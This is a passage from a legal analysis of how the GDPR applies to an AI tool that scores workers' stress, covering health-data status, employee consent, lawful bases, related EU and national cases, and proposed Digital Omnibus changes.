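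*Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, shows why. Reed Smith recounts that an anonymous user of an online marketplace posted a fake advertisement presenting a woman as a sex worker, with her real photograph and phone number. According to EU Law Analysis (2025), the Court treated the claim about her sex life as sensitive data whether or not it was true. A false claim of this kind can do as much damage as a true one, and so can a false "high burnout risk" label next to the name of someone up for promotion.

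A vendor therefore can't avoid Article 9 by admitting that its tool is unreliable. If information showing that someone is well can also be health data, as Ienca and Malgieri argue, then the firm holds health data on everyone it scores, including the 745 workers the tool did not flag. A wrong score may also breach the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

### Whether stress is a health state or an emotion

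The firm's best remaining argument is that stress has nothing to do with health status. People feel stressed before a deadline and are fine by the weekend, and even burnout is not universally accepted as a medical condition. None of the judgments above involved a stress score, so the Court could still accept this argument.

Ienca and Malgieri do not consider emotions sensitive in themselves, and they find it difficult to classify emotional information as sensitive when software detects it from text or voice recordings. They think consumer devices that report on a person's concentration or overall mental wellbeing probably don't process sensitive data either, unless someone can use the readings to infer the person's mental health status.

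That exception is large and has probably grown. Ienca and Malgieri published their article in April 2022, a few months before the judgment in OT, and the Court has since accepted indirect and uncertain deductions. Their article also supports both sides, because elsewhere they write that the concept of mental health should include any form of affective state.

The GDPR has no separate category for emotions, so a reading can describe an emotion and also reveal something about health. Whether it does depends largely on what the tool reports. A note that a worker sounded irritated on one phone call reveals little about that person's health. A weekly score that stays above 80 for a month suggests lasting strain, which is much closer to what burnout questionnaires measure. A vendor that fitted its model to answers from such a questionnaire, or that advertises early detection of burnout, can hardly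 claim that the score is unrelated to mental health.

Ienca and Malgieri would prefer legal protection to depend less on this distinction. They point out that information about a person's thoughts and feelings can be among the most intimate there is and still get only ordinary protection, because it fits no category in Article 9. They therefore propose the concept of mental data, meaning any data that someone can organise and process to infer a person's mental states, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions. They recommend interpreting the GDPR with more attention to the characteristics of the processing and less to the category of data, and they propose a special impact assessment for mental data.

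Under this approach, it would matter much less whether a score of 82 describes a health state or an emotion. The firm evaluates its workers, monitors them systematically and uses new technology to do so, and EU regulators already treat each of these as a sign of high risk.

If a court decided that stress was only an emotion, the proposal's special impact assessment would not fully replace the lost protection of Article 9. The assessment makes a company analyse and reduce the risks, whereas Article 9 starts from a prohibition. The proposal's definition of mental data is also extremely wide, since someone could infer a mental state from almost any message or click. CIPL makes much the same complaint about the current Article 9. Like the proposal, CIPL's approach would focus the law more on the processing than on the category of data, but CIPL hopes for fewer restrictions.

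### A test for the example firm

To classify a record in the firm's tool, a reader can work through four questions in order.

1. Can someone link the record to a particular worker? If not, it is not personal data and the GDPR does not apply to it.
2. Does the record make a claim about the worker's physical or mental condition, or about a future risk to it? If so, it is health data, even if the claim is wrong.
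3. If it makes no such claim, does the firm or the vendor use it to infer one? If so, the firm should treat it as health data too.
4. If nobody uses it in this way, could someone still deduce something about the worker's health from it, perhaps by combining it with other data? If so, it is probably health data on the Court's reading, although the UK regulator would be more lenient. If not, it is ordinary personal data and stays outside Article 9.

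The weekly stress score meets the second test, at least if it reflects more than a passing mood. Most of the chat messages and all of the typing data contain no claim about health, but they meet the third test because the tool uses them to calculate the score.

Filtering out messages that mention doctors or illness would not be enough. After the OT ruling, Van Bael & Bellis warned in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that removing sensitive fields from a database may not suffice, because a model can still rely on proxies for them. Calling the score an "energy index" wouldn't help either, since the stated purpose is irrelevant and a manager would soon work out what a low number meant.

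The answer is the same for the manager version and the worker-only version. Enqvist and Litins'ka explain in *Employee Health Data in European Law* that the GDPR's protection depends on whether data is processed, not on how the processing affects the worker's private life. They contrast this with the European Convention on Human Rights, under which an employee generally has to show serious consequences, or a decision based on something private such as an illness. A worker in Milan can therefore rely on Article 9 even if no manager ever opens the dashboard. In the group version, the average for a large department may not be personal data, but the individual scores behind it are health data.

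The firm could stay outside Article 9 more easily by measuring work instead of workers' stress. For example, a report that the Berlin sales team spent 19 hours in meetings last week contains no claim about anyone's health.

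## Deciding whether workers' consent can count

Consent could in principle give the example firm both the lawful basis and the Article 9 exception it needs for its stress scores, and a sign-up form costs almost nothing. But EU regulators presume that workers usually aren't free to refuse their employer. They accept some exceptions, and the worker-only version of the tool is fairly close to one.

### What valid consent requires

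Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent is invalid if any of these elements is missing, and the firm could fail on each of them.

| Element | What it means | How the firm could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The worker can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it | A team leader asks who hasn't joined yet |
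| Specific | The worker can choose separately for each purpose | One box covers the weekly score, the group report and the vendor's own research |
| Informed | The worker knows who is responsible, which data the tool uses and why, and that withdrawal is possible | The form promises "wellbeing insights" and doesn't mention typing |
| Unambiguous | The worker does something to agree | The tool arrives switched on and nobody turns it off |

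Article 7 also requires the firm to be able to prove that each worker consented. A written request for consent must be clearly separate from other matters, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. It also counts heavily against the consent if a contract is conditional on it but doesn't need the data, so a clause in the employment contract won't work. Under Recital 42, consent is not "freely given" if the person cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". Recital 43 rules out consent in a specific case where there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides.

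The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the member states' data protection authorities, gives the most detailed official interpretation of these rules in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The guidelines list the minimum information a consent request must contain and add that people sometimes need more to understand what they are agreeing to. Workers asked to accept a stress tool probably do need more, because they can hardly judge whether to accept it if they don't know that most of its warnings could be false.

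For health data, Article 9(2)(a) requires "explicit" consent, which means the worker must expressly state their agreement, for example by signing a document, completing an electronic form or replying "I agree" to an e-mail. The EDPB would accept a box next to "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data", but not the statement "It is clear to me that my data will be processed". An explicit statement makes consent easier to prove but does not make it freely given, because a worker may still sign under pressure from the employer.

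### Why regulators presume that workers can't refuse

The presumption against workers' consent is older than the GDPR. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, restated it in Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work, and the EDPB later adopted it. Workers depend on their employer for their income, so someone who refuses a request may suffer for it or fear that they will. The EDPB refers to "the fear or real risk" of harm, so fear can be enough to make consent invalid. The test is hard to meet even for employers who don't intend to punish anyone, because workers can't know that when they are asked to consent.

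The Article 29 Working Party thought that refusing consent was especially likely to harm workers when the employer tracks their behaviour over time, as a weekly stress score does. It was even stricter about employers that give staff wearable devices to monitor their health, writing that valid explicit consent was "highly unlikely" because the data are sensitive and the worker depends on the employer financially.

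Both bodies accept exceptions. In the EDPB's example, a film crew is working in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. Consent can be free here because refusing has "no adverse consequences at all".

These documents guide regulators but don't bind the courts, and the GDPR's text leaves more room for consent. Recital 43 gives public authorities as its main example of an imbalance and doesn't mention employers. Recital 155 allows national rules on when employers may use data on the basis of an employee's consent, which would make little sense if such consent were never valid. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary for organisations, is blunter and gives the employment relationship as an example of an imbalance that prevents consent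 from being freely given. But it describes itself as a simplified overview and refers readers to the full guidelines, so the exception for cases where workers can refuse without harm presumably still stands.

### What went wrong at PwC in Greece

In July 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined PwC Business Solutions, a Greek company in the PwC accounting group, €150,000 for relying on its employees' consent. The company had asked them to sign a "Statement of Acceptance of Terms of Personal Data Processing" (Bloomberg Law, *PwC's Data Practices Rejected in GDPR Rebuke*, 2019). The accountants' union for the Athens region had complained, according to Mondaq. The company had 490 employees in Greece, according to Ius Laboris (2019), a network of employment law firms.

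The summary of decision 26/2019 by the Hellenic DPA (2019) states that consent in employment cannot be regarded as free, because of the clear imbalance between the parties. The authority also objected more narrowly that consent was the wrong legal basis, because PwC was using the data to perform employment contracts, meet legal obligations and run the business. PwC had given employees the false impression that their agreement mattered, and had never told them the real basis. The decision is therefore weaker evidence against relying on consent for a tool that workers really could decline.

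Two other parts of the decision matter more to the example firm. PwC had asked employees to acknowledge in writing that the data it held were relevant and appropriate, and the Hellenic DPA found that this shifted the company's burden of proof onto its staff. A form in which Berlin workers confirm that stress scores are "necessary for the organisation of work" would repeat the mistake. The DPA also ruled out changing the legal basis later. If the firm asks for consent and a worker withdraws it, the firm can't keep processing the data by claiming a legitimate interest.

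The fine was less than 0.4% of PwC's annual net turnover of €41.9 million. The authority also gave the company three months to bring its handling of employee data into line with the GDPR, which may have been a greater burden than the fine.

### How the German rule differs

Section 26(2) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) sets out how to judge whether an employee's consent was free. According to the English text on DSGVO-Portal, the assessor must consider how dependent the employee is and the circumstances in which they agreed. Consent may be free "in particular" if it brings the employee a legal or economic advantage, or if employer and employee are pursuing the same interests. Consent must normally be written or electronic.

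The EDPB starts from a presumption against consent and allows exceptions, while the German provision describes when consent may be free. The explanatory memorandum to the German bill gave a workplace health-promotion scheme as an example of an advantage to the worker. The firm could therefore argue that a worker in Berlin gains from an early warning of burnout and that both sides want less stress. That argument is plausible if only the worker sees the score, but the interests of the worker and the firm clearly diverge once a manager can use the score when deciding on a promotion.

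The provision's legal status is uncertain, however. ILN, an international network of law firms, reports that the Federal Labour Court held section 26 incompatible with EU law in May 2023, after a similar provision had failed because it merely repeated the GDPR's legal bases. Subsection 2 does more than repeat them, so it may survive, but relying on it alone would be unwise. A ministerial draft of October 2024 proposed explicit conditions for voluntary employee consent, but Germany had not enacted it by early 2025.

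### What research says about refusing

Few studies ask directly whether workers feel able to decline. Yu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept that unequal power can make consent at work less free. They argue that participants therefore need a visible way to pause and resume sensing, particularly because the study also used a camera and an eye tracker. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't show whether workers would dare to pause sensing if their employer ran the system.

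A voluntary mental health app called EMPOWER offers better evidence, because employers invited their own staff to use it. For *Uptake and engagement with digital mental health in the workplace*, Peeters, de Mul and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 employees and 24 employers in Spain, Finland and Poland before they had access to the full app, and 16 employees and 12 employers afterwards. Worries about anonymity discouraged people from using the app, while clear information about privacy helped. Plenty of people evidently felt able not to use it, since the researchers could compare active with inactive users. But everyone in the study had already agreed to take part in a trial, so it can't show how many people joined because they felt they had to.

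Peeters and colleagues also found that strong employer involvement supported uptake. That involvement complicates relying on consent, because an app is harder to refuse when a manager enthusiastically recommends it.

The most direct study is *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), for which Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues held six focus groups with 15 people from 10 organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. The participants included managers, lawyers, software developers and union organisers. They imagined that their workplace had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and shows the insights to the worker. In the scenario, using the app was optional, but managers encouraged it.

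That is very close to the worker-only version of the firm's tool, and the participants still described pressures that would make it hard to say no. They wanted changes to the technology and to the policies around it, so a better consent form would not have satisfied them. One proposal the researchers put to them was a conversation with their manager and an Amellio developer about any concerns. The developer could answer technical questions, but a reluctant worker would have to reveal their reluctance to their manager, who might be the person they are worried about. Chowdhary and colleagues had 15 participants, recruited partly through contacts, so they can show how the pressure works but not how many workers would feel it. The app was also hypothetical, and people may behave differently with a real one.

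### The case for letting workers decide

Some workers would like an early warning that they are heading for burnout, and an employer may be the only one willing to pay for it. A blanket presumption against consent treats these workers as unable to make a choice they make freely when they buy a smartwatch for themselves. The EDPB notes that explicit consent is the only exception left for health data when no other exception in Article 9 applies. If the other exceptions, which the next section covers, don't fit a wellbeing tool, ruling out consent also rules out the tool, even for workers who want it.

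The UK regulator, the ICO, is less strict about this. Its *What if we carry out health monitoring?* calls consent "rarely appropriate" at work but accepts it for an optional wellbeing programme. In its example, office staff may download a fitness app that monitors their activity, can leave at any time and face no adverse consequences for declining. The employer can then consider consent as its lawful basis and explicit consent as its condition for using health data. The ICO doesn't require that the names of those who join be hidden from the employer.

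The argument for accepting workers' consent is stronger where the employer can't see who has refused, because the case against it depends on the fear that the employer will react badly to a refusal. The Article 29 Working Party comes close to accepting this. In one of its examples, an organisation gives its staff fitness trackers as a general gift. Only the worker may see the health data, and any exchange of data is between the worker and the company that provides the device. A request for consent would then come from a company with no power over the worker's pay.

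This argument is convincing but incomplete, because workers also have to believe that the employer can't see. They may reasonably doubt this when the software runs on a laptop that the company's IT department manages.

### Testing the three versions

Consent to **the manager version** almost certainly doesn't count. If nine members of a ten-person team in Berlin agree to it, the manager's screen shows nine scores and a gap. This reveals who refused to the person most able to retaliate. Withdrawing later may be worse, because someone who leaves after three weeks above 80 draws attention to the scores they want to hide.

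**The worker-only version** has the best chance, but it still differs from the fitness tracker in the Working Party's example. The firm chose the tool, supplies the chat messages and typing data, and remains the controller, while the vendor works on its behalf. To make consent credible, the firm would have to leave the tool off by default, let workers sign up directly with the vendor, and never receive a list of who signed up. The vendor's invoice shouldn't identify them either, for example by listing licences by employee.

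The firm must then be able to prove consent without knowing who gave it. The vendor could keep the records on the firm's behalf and disclose them only to a regulator or a court. The EDPB lets controllers choose how they prove consent, so this arrangement seems possible, but I know of no rule that guarantees it will be enough.

Consent also covers only the data of the person who gives it. If a worker who has consented writes "Anna is back in hospital", the tool processes information about Anna's health, and Anna may never have consented. Limiting the tool to typing rhythm would avoid this, but the score would lose whatever the content of the messages adds.

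**The group version** gives the firm only averages, but the Article 29 Working Party considered it unlawful for an employer to have a third party collect health data from wearables, even if the employer received only aggregated information. It warned that an employer could single out individuals even in a workforce of more than a thousand by combining the results with other data. The example firm has 1,000 workers, and far fewer in Berlin. Its best argument is that workers who join voluntarily and anonymously are in a different position from workers whose employer gives them trackers, but little in the opinion supports this.

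### Withdrawal, rewards and pressure from colleagues

If workers can join with one click, they must be able to leave about as easily. The EDPB gives the example of a festival that collects consent online but makes customers phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw it, which breaches Article 7(3). A firm that lets workers join in the app but makes them e-mail HR to leave would have the same problem and would also learn who was leaving. After a withdrawal, the vendor must stop scoring the worker and must delete the data unless another purpose with its own legal basis justifies keeping them. Scores it calculated before the withdrawal remain lawful if the consent was valid, so the firm needn't recall group reports that already include them.

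Rewards are harder to judge. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, which discusses pre-GDPR law, quotes legal scholar Eleni Kosta's view that positive pressure leaves consent free but negative pressure makes it invalid.

 

*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) also concedes that the two can be difficult to tell apart. A bonus of €50 a month for joining rewards those who accept, but leaves anyone who refuses €600 a year worse off than colleagues who join. The EDPB doesn't forbid all incentives, though the firm would have to prove that consent was still free. The German provision treats an economic advantage as a sign that consent was freely given, whereas the Article 29 Working Party accepted consent only when "no consequences at all" followed from accepting or refusing. With a cash bonus, the payroll department also learns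 who joined. Free coaching sessions from the vendor, open to everyone whether or not they accept scoring, would avoid both problems.

Colleagues can pressure workers to join even when managers don't. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) argues that management can manufacture workers' participation, and that researchers rarely examine game-like features at work as a way of producing consent. Suppose a firm promises each team an extra half-day off if 80% of its members join. If seven people in a team of ten have joined, the team needs only one more, so those seven have a reason to find out who the other three are and pressure them, even if the firm never asks for names.

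## Finding a lawful basis other than consent

If the example firm wants a stress score for everyone in Milan and Berlin, consent won't be enough even where it is valid, because some workers will refuse. The firm then has to find two other grounds in the GDPR rather than one, because the scores are very probably health data.

### Why one ground is not enough

Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether an Article 9 exception was enough without a lawful basis under Article 6. The CJEU decided the case, *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst der Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (C-667/21), in December 2023.

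ZQ worked in IT at a medical service that checks, for Germany's statutory health insurers, whether people on sick leave are unfit for work. After he had been ill for months, his insurer ordered a report on him from the service. One of its doctors phoned ZQ's doctor and wrote a report that included his diagnosis. According to Fingerle, in *Protection of employee data, processing of health data in the employment relationship*, ZQ then asked a colleague in IT to find the report in the archive, and she photographed it and sent him the pictures. He sued his employer for damages, arguing that a different medical service should have assessed him.

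The CJEU ruled that using health data under the exception for occupational medicine is lawful only if at least one Article 6 basis also applies. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, the Court did not state this in general terms, but the ruling can only be understood as applying to all special-category data. The National Law Review interprets the judgment the same way.

The lists in Articles 6 and 9(2) match only in part, and that is where most of the firm's difficulties begin.

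| Article 6 basis | Closest Article 9 exception | Main problem for a stress score |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Explicit consent | Workers are rarely free to refuse |
| Contract | None | The job can go on without a score |
| Legal obligation | Obligations and rights under employment law | No general duty to score individuals |
| Vital interests | Vital interests of someone unable to consent | Meant for emergencies |
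| Public task | Substantial public interest, public health | A private employer normally has no such task |
| Legitimate interests | None | Milder measures exist, and workers' interests weigh heavily |

The Article 9 exception for occupational medicine is not tied to a particular legal basis in Article 6. *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke*, a commentary on the pharmacy case, points out that contract has no equivalent in Article 9. Legitimate interests have none either. A firm that relies on either basis for its typing data still needs an Article 9 exception for the score.

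### Contract and legitimate interests

An employer may use data that it needs to perform its contract with the worker, such as a bank account number for paying wages. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU held that the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to something integral to the contract. A saleswoman in Berlin can sell, and the firm can pay her, without anyone estimating her stress. Adding a clause about the tool to her contract wouldn't help, because mentioning the processing in a contract doesn't make it indispensable.

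Legitimate interests are a more flexible basis. The firm has to name a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the worker's interests or fundamental rights don't override it. The first step is easy, since preventing burnout and reducing sick leave are legitimate aims. The second is harder, because processing isn't necessary if a less intrusive measure would reasonably work as well. In the third, it counts against the firm if workers wouldn't expect it to use their data this way.

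The manager version would almost certainly fail the third step, since a worker can lose a promotion over a score that is probably wrong. The worker-only version has a much better chance of passing it, although the vendor still reads everyone's messages to produce a number that some workers don't want. The group version probably fails the second step if an anonymous survey would give the firm the same averages.

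Workers can object under Article 21 to processing based on legitimate interests, for reasons connected with their own situation. The firm must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A public authority can't use this basis for its official tasks.

### The duty to prevent stress

Employers have a much better argument in health and safety law. Directive 89/391, the EU's general law on safety at work, makes employers responsible for workers' health "in every aspect related to the work" and requires them to assess the risks. The directive doesn't mention stress, but Germany's Occupational Safety Act lists mental strain among the risks an employer must assess, and Italy's Legislative Decree 81/2008 requires the assessment to cover work-related stress.

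This could give the firm both grounds. Article 6(1)(c) covers processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, and Article 9(2)(b) covers processing that is necessary to carry out obligations in the field of employment law. The argument is that an employer can't prevent harm it doesn't know about, and that the usual ways of finding out are poor. A yearly survey may come months too late. Many people don't answer, and those who do may not answer honestly. A tool that runs every week could warn the firm before someone collapses. If the firm had bought a tool that worked but didn't use it, a worker who then fell ill might reasonably ask why.

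The argument is weakest where it moves from assessing risks to scoring people. The directive requires employers to avoid risks, to combat them at source and to put collective protection before individual protection. If the Berlin sales department has nine people doing the work of twelve, the source of the risk is understaffing, and the firm can learn this without knowing who is suffering most. The directive does provide for checks on individual health, but each worker may have them "if he so wishes".

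Italian employers can meet their legal duty on work-related stress by following an official method that doesn't require them to estimate any worker's state of mind. They start with objective indicators for groups of similar workers, such as absences, staff turnover, working hours and workload. If these point to a problem and corrective measures don't solve it, employers ask the workers themselves through questionnaires, interviews or group discussions.

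Article 9(2)(b) also requires EU law, national law or a collective agreement to authorise the processing and provide appropriate safeguards for workers. A general duty to keep people safe is a weak basis for reading their chat messages. EU legislators have been explicit when they wanted software to detect a mental state. For example, the vehicle safety rules require new cars and lorries to have a system that warns drowsy drivers. They also require the system to delete its data immediately after processing and forbid passing the data to third parties. No comparable EU rule requires or allows employers to detect stress in office workers.

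The poor accuracy of such tools is a further problem, because both grounds require the processing to be necessary. Although surveys have faults, employers can use them to ask workers directly about their stress and mental health.

Measuring workload instead is usually less intrusive, though that depends on how closely the employer monitors workers. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court considered "workload statistics" that recorded the individual work steps of an insurer's claims handlers throughout their working time, to find out who was overloaded. The scheme had the legal force of an agreement with the works council, the body that represents staff, but the court held it invalid because the permanent pressure of being watched intruded too far on the workers' personality rights. Counting meeting hours or late-night e-mails for a whole team avoids most of that pressure.

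The health and safety argument could succeed in narrower cases. An employer with crane operators on night shifts has to manage an immediate danger to life, and might be able to show that rest breaks and rota changes had failed. It would have a much stronger case than an office employer that has never tried a survey, but it would still need a law or collective agreement that authorises the monitoring.

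### What the occupational physician could do

Article 9(2)(h) allows health data to be used when necessary for preventive or occupational medicine or to assess whether an employee can work. The processing must have a basis in law or in a contract with a health professional. Article 9(3) also requires that it be done by, or under the responsibility of, someone bound by professional secrecy.

ZQ's employer relied on this exception. The CJEU accepted that an organisation can use it for its own employee's data, provided it acts as a medical service and not as an employer. The organisation doesn't have to send the employee to a neutral outsider, and Article 9(3) doesn't by itself require it to bar all the employee's colleagues from seeing the file. Member states may add such a requirement, and the GDPR's general security rules may also require some limits on colleagues' access.

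The medical service had done a lot to separate its two roles. A special unit handled cases involving its own staff, with a closed area in the IT system and access rights tied to each person's tasks. Certain members of the unit in Duisburg handled the cases of employees who worked in Düsseldorf. The nine IT staff also had access, but only for their work. The only proven unauthorised access was one that ZQ had arranged himself. In June 2024 the Federal Labour Court dismissed ZQ's claim, as Fingerle reports, partly because everyone with access was bound by either professional secrecy or the confidentiality that German law imposes on social insurance bodies.

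Managers have no such duty of secrecy, so this exception can't cover sending them the scores. The firm could instead send the scores only to the occupational physicians in Milan and Berlin. The vendor would then have to work under the physicians' responsibility, and nobody in Ohio could have login access to individual scores.

Even then, the firm's purpose would be quite different from the insurer's in ZQ's case. The insurer had a statutory task and wanted a report on one person who was already on sick leave, whereas the firm would be screening a whole workforce, most of whom have never seen a doctor about stress. On the figures in the earlier worked example, most of the people the physicians called in would not have the condition. Fingerle concludes more generally that employers may process health data within a legal mandate. The firm has no such mandate. In Italy, the company doctor examines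 workers in the cases the law provides for, or when a worker asks for an examination because of a risk at work. A worker worried by a high score could therefore take it to the doctor without the employer screening anyone.

### Reusing data collected for something else

The firm already has most of the data the tool would use. Its chat system stores messages so that colleagues can work together, and its security software may log laptop activity to catch intruders. The GDPR restricts reusing this data for a new purpose, such as scoring workers' stress.

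Article 6(4) of the GDPR allows three ways to justify a new use of workers' data. The worker can consent, a law can specifically allow the new use for certain important public aims, or the new purpose can be compatible with the old one. To judge compatibility, the firm must consider at least five factors.

| Factor | Turning chat messages into a stress score |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak: people write to get work done, and the score evaluates their state of mind |
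| Context and relationship | Workers depend on the employer and wouldn't expect this use |
| Type of data | Some messages mention illness, and the result is itself health data |
| Consequences | Serious if a manager sees the score, milder if only the worker does |
| Safeguards | Encryption and strict access limits help somewhat |

The CJEU applied this test in *Digi* (C-77/21) in 2022, looking for a specific, logical and sufficiently close link between the purposes. A Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database to fix technical errors. The Court thought this could be compatible with the original purpose, since customers benefit when the service works, but it objected to keeping the database after the tests were over. Reading old chat logs to restore a crashed messaging server would pass the same test, but reading them for signs of exhaustion almost certainly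 wouldn't.

Even if a firm could defend reusing typing logs as compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, it would still need an Article 9 exception for the score.

The same rule covers later uses of the scores. Suppose the firm introduces the worker-only version to promote wellbeing, and two years later it has to dismiss 50 people in Berlin. Someone in HR will notice that the vendor holds two years of weekly data on who copes well under pressure. Using the scores to choose whom to dismiss would be incompatible with the purpose the workers were told about. A safeguard that stops the employer from obtaining the scores at all protects workers better than a policy against using them.

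### National rules and works agreements

Article 88 lets member states adopt "more specific rules" on workers' data, by law or through collective agreements. The CJEU's rulings in two German cases largely prevent employers from relying on such rules for a lawful basis that the GDPR itself doesn't provide.

The first, C-34/21, arose from lessons by video conference during the pandemic. The education ministry in the state of Hesse asked pupils or their parents, but not teachers, to consent to the live streaming, and the teachers' staff council objected. The ministry relied on a state law that allowed processing where it was necessary for the employment relationship. In March 2023 the CJEU held that a national rule doesn't count as "more specific" if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. The rule must add provisions specific to the workplace and include suitable measures to protect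 workers' dignity, interests and fundamental rights.

The main German provision on employee data, section 26(1) of the Federal Data Protection Act, is worded very similarly, so the judgment affected nearly every employer in the country. Hamburg's data protection authority advised companies to continue processing and check case by case whether contract or legal obligation under Article 6 could serve as the basis instead, according to JD Supra. It also called for a federal law on employee data, as DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI issues statement following CJEU ruling* reports. Switching bases changes little for payroll, but a stress tool that relied on the German provision would have to be reassessed under the bases discussed above.

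The second case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *MK v K GmbH* (2024, C-65/23), concerned works agreements, which German employers make with their works councils. A German company had moved staff data from its old software to Workday, a cloud system that its American parent group was introducing everywhere. The works agreement for the test phase listed what the company could transfer, such as names, starting dates and work telephone numbers. According to MK, who chaired the works council, the company also sent salary details, tax numbers, private contact information and marital status to a server in the United States.

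The Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether data use under a works agreement must also meet the rest of the GDPR, and whether judges should defer to the employer and works council on what is necessary. The Court of Justice ruled that a works agreement must satisfy Articles 5, 6 and 9, and that national courts must be able to review necessity in full and must disregard any clause that does not comply. Employers and works councils know the workplace far better than judges do, and the Court of Justice accepted that they are generally well placed to judge necessity. But it worried that they might compromise for economic or practical reasons at the expense of workers' rights. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded MK €200 for the loss of control over his data.

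Suppose the works council in Berlin agrees to the manager version in exchange for a new canteen and two extra days of holiday. This could count as the collective agreement that Article 9(2)(b) mentions. Without an agreement, the firm would have trouble introducing the tool in Germany, because works councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff. But a worker could still argue in court that the scores are unnecessary, and the judge would have to examine that question from scratch. The agreement helps much more if it limits the tool, for example by ruling out individual scores.

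Italy has used Article 88 to be stricter than the GDPR. Article 113 of its data protection code refers to the Workers' Statute of 1970, which forbids employers to investigate facts that are irrelevant to a worker's professional aptitude. The ban also covers investigations through third parties, so an employer can't avoid it by hiring a vendor. The firm might argue that resilience under pressure is part of professional aptitude, at least for an air traffic controller, but this argument is weak for most office jobs. If the firm calls the score an aptitude test, it will also find it hard to keep describing the score as a wellbeing measure.

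### Two employers that recorded workers' illnesses

No European authority appears to have fined an employer for stress scores of this kind, but two cases about notes on workers' health are similar.

In October 2020 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined the clothing company H&M about €35.3 million. At its service centre in Nuremberg, team leaders held "welcome back talks" with employees who returned from holiday or sick leave, then recorded what they heard, including symptoms and diagnoses. Some also picked up details about family problems and religious beliefs in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, which went back to at least 2014, and the company used them along with performance data to profile employees and make decisions about them. Staff found out in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for a few hours.

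In February 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, inspected an Amazon warehouse in Passo Corese, near Rome, which employs about 1,822 people. The Garante's decision no. 107, *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026), is addressed to Amazon Italia Logistica. The company used a platform linked to its attendance records that prompted managers to talk to a worker, for instance after any unplanned absence. Managers typed short notes about these talks into a free-text field.

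The inspectors found notes about Crohn's disease, a pacemaker, herniated discs and high blood pressure. Others described a father's terminal illness, a worker's separation, and who had gone on strike and why. Amazon kept the notes throughout a worker's employment and up to ten years afterwards. The site's operations managers could see the data of everyone who worked there, and development teams could see it in raw form.

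The Garante held that the notes on illness, strikes and private life broke Article 113, because they were irrelevant to professional aptitude. It also found breaches of Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR and of the principles of lawfulness, data minimisation and storage limitation. It wrote that employers can, as a rule, rely on contract and legal obligation as lawful bases for processing ordinary data, and on the employment-law exception in Article 9(2)(b) for special-category data. The authority's English translation omits the words "as a rule", which are in the Italian original, and so makes the list look exhaustive.

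The authority immediately and permanently barred Amazon from using the notes and gave it seven days to report on a check of every other site using the same platform. It imposed no fine at that stage, and its investigation was still open.

Part of the platform resembles the example firm's tool. Each month it recommended talks based on the Bradford Factor, a score that gives more weight to short, frequent absences. The usual formula multiplies the square of the number of absences by the total days missed. One ten-day absence scores 10 (1² × 10), while ten one-day absences score 1,000 (10² × 10). People with migraine or Crohn's disease will tend to have high scores, so the score may well reveal something about health. The order covers the notes and four cameras near toilets and break areas, but not the score. The decision therefore neither approves automatic scores nor, so far, bans them.

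The example firm's manager version has no free-text field, but a manager who sees "stress: 88" will ask what is wrong, and the worker's answer is the kind of information both authorities objected to. If the manager writes it down, the firm will have a file like the Amazon one.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission published the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The part that postpones AI Act deadlines took effect in July 2026, while the part that amends the GDPR is still going through the legislature. A Council of the EU note describes two proposed changes to the GDPR's grounds for processing. Article 88c would cover developing and operating AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, and Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception for special-category data.

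The member states' compromise text in the Council of April 2026 explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later draft also deleted the article, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June. But the position that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 includes the rule as Article 88 bis.

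*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a proposal that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. They would still have to weigh those interests against people's own, because this balancing is part of the legal basis. Training data could contain health data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties. The definition of personal data would not change.

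The privacy organisation noyb is much more critical of the text. Its *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) argues that the rule would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as it happens "in the context of AI". That goes further than the text Cornelißen describes, since companies relying on legitimate interests have always had to weigh them against people's interests and rights, but companies would certainly argue that the legislators had already done this weighing for them. noyb also points out, correctly, that the safeguards the Council added, such as the right to object, already apply today. Workers would therefore gain little new protection.

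The rule would let the example firm claim more confidently that it has a legitimate interest in running an AI tool, but the firm would still need an Article 9 exception for the scores. The incidental exception doesn't fit a tool whose purpose is to produce health data. The vendor might use that exception for a remark about a hospital visit that happens to appear in its training messages, but not for the burnout questionnaires it fits the model to, because it collects those deliberately.

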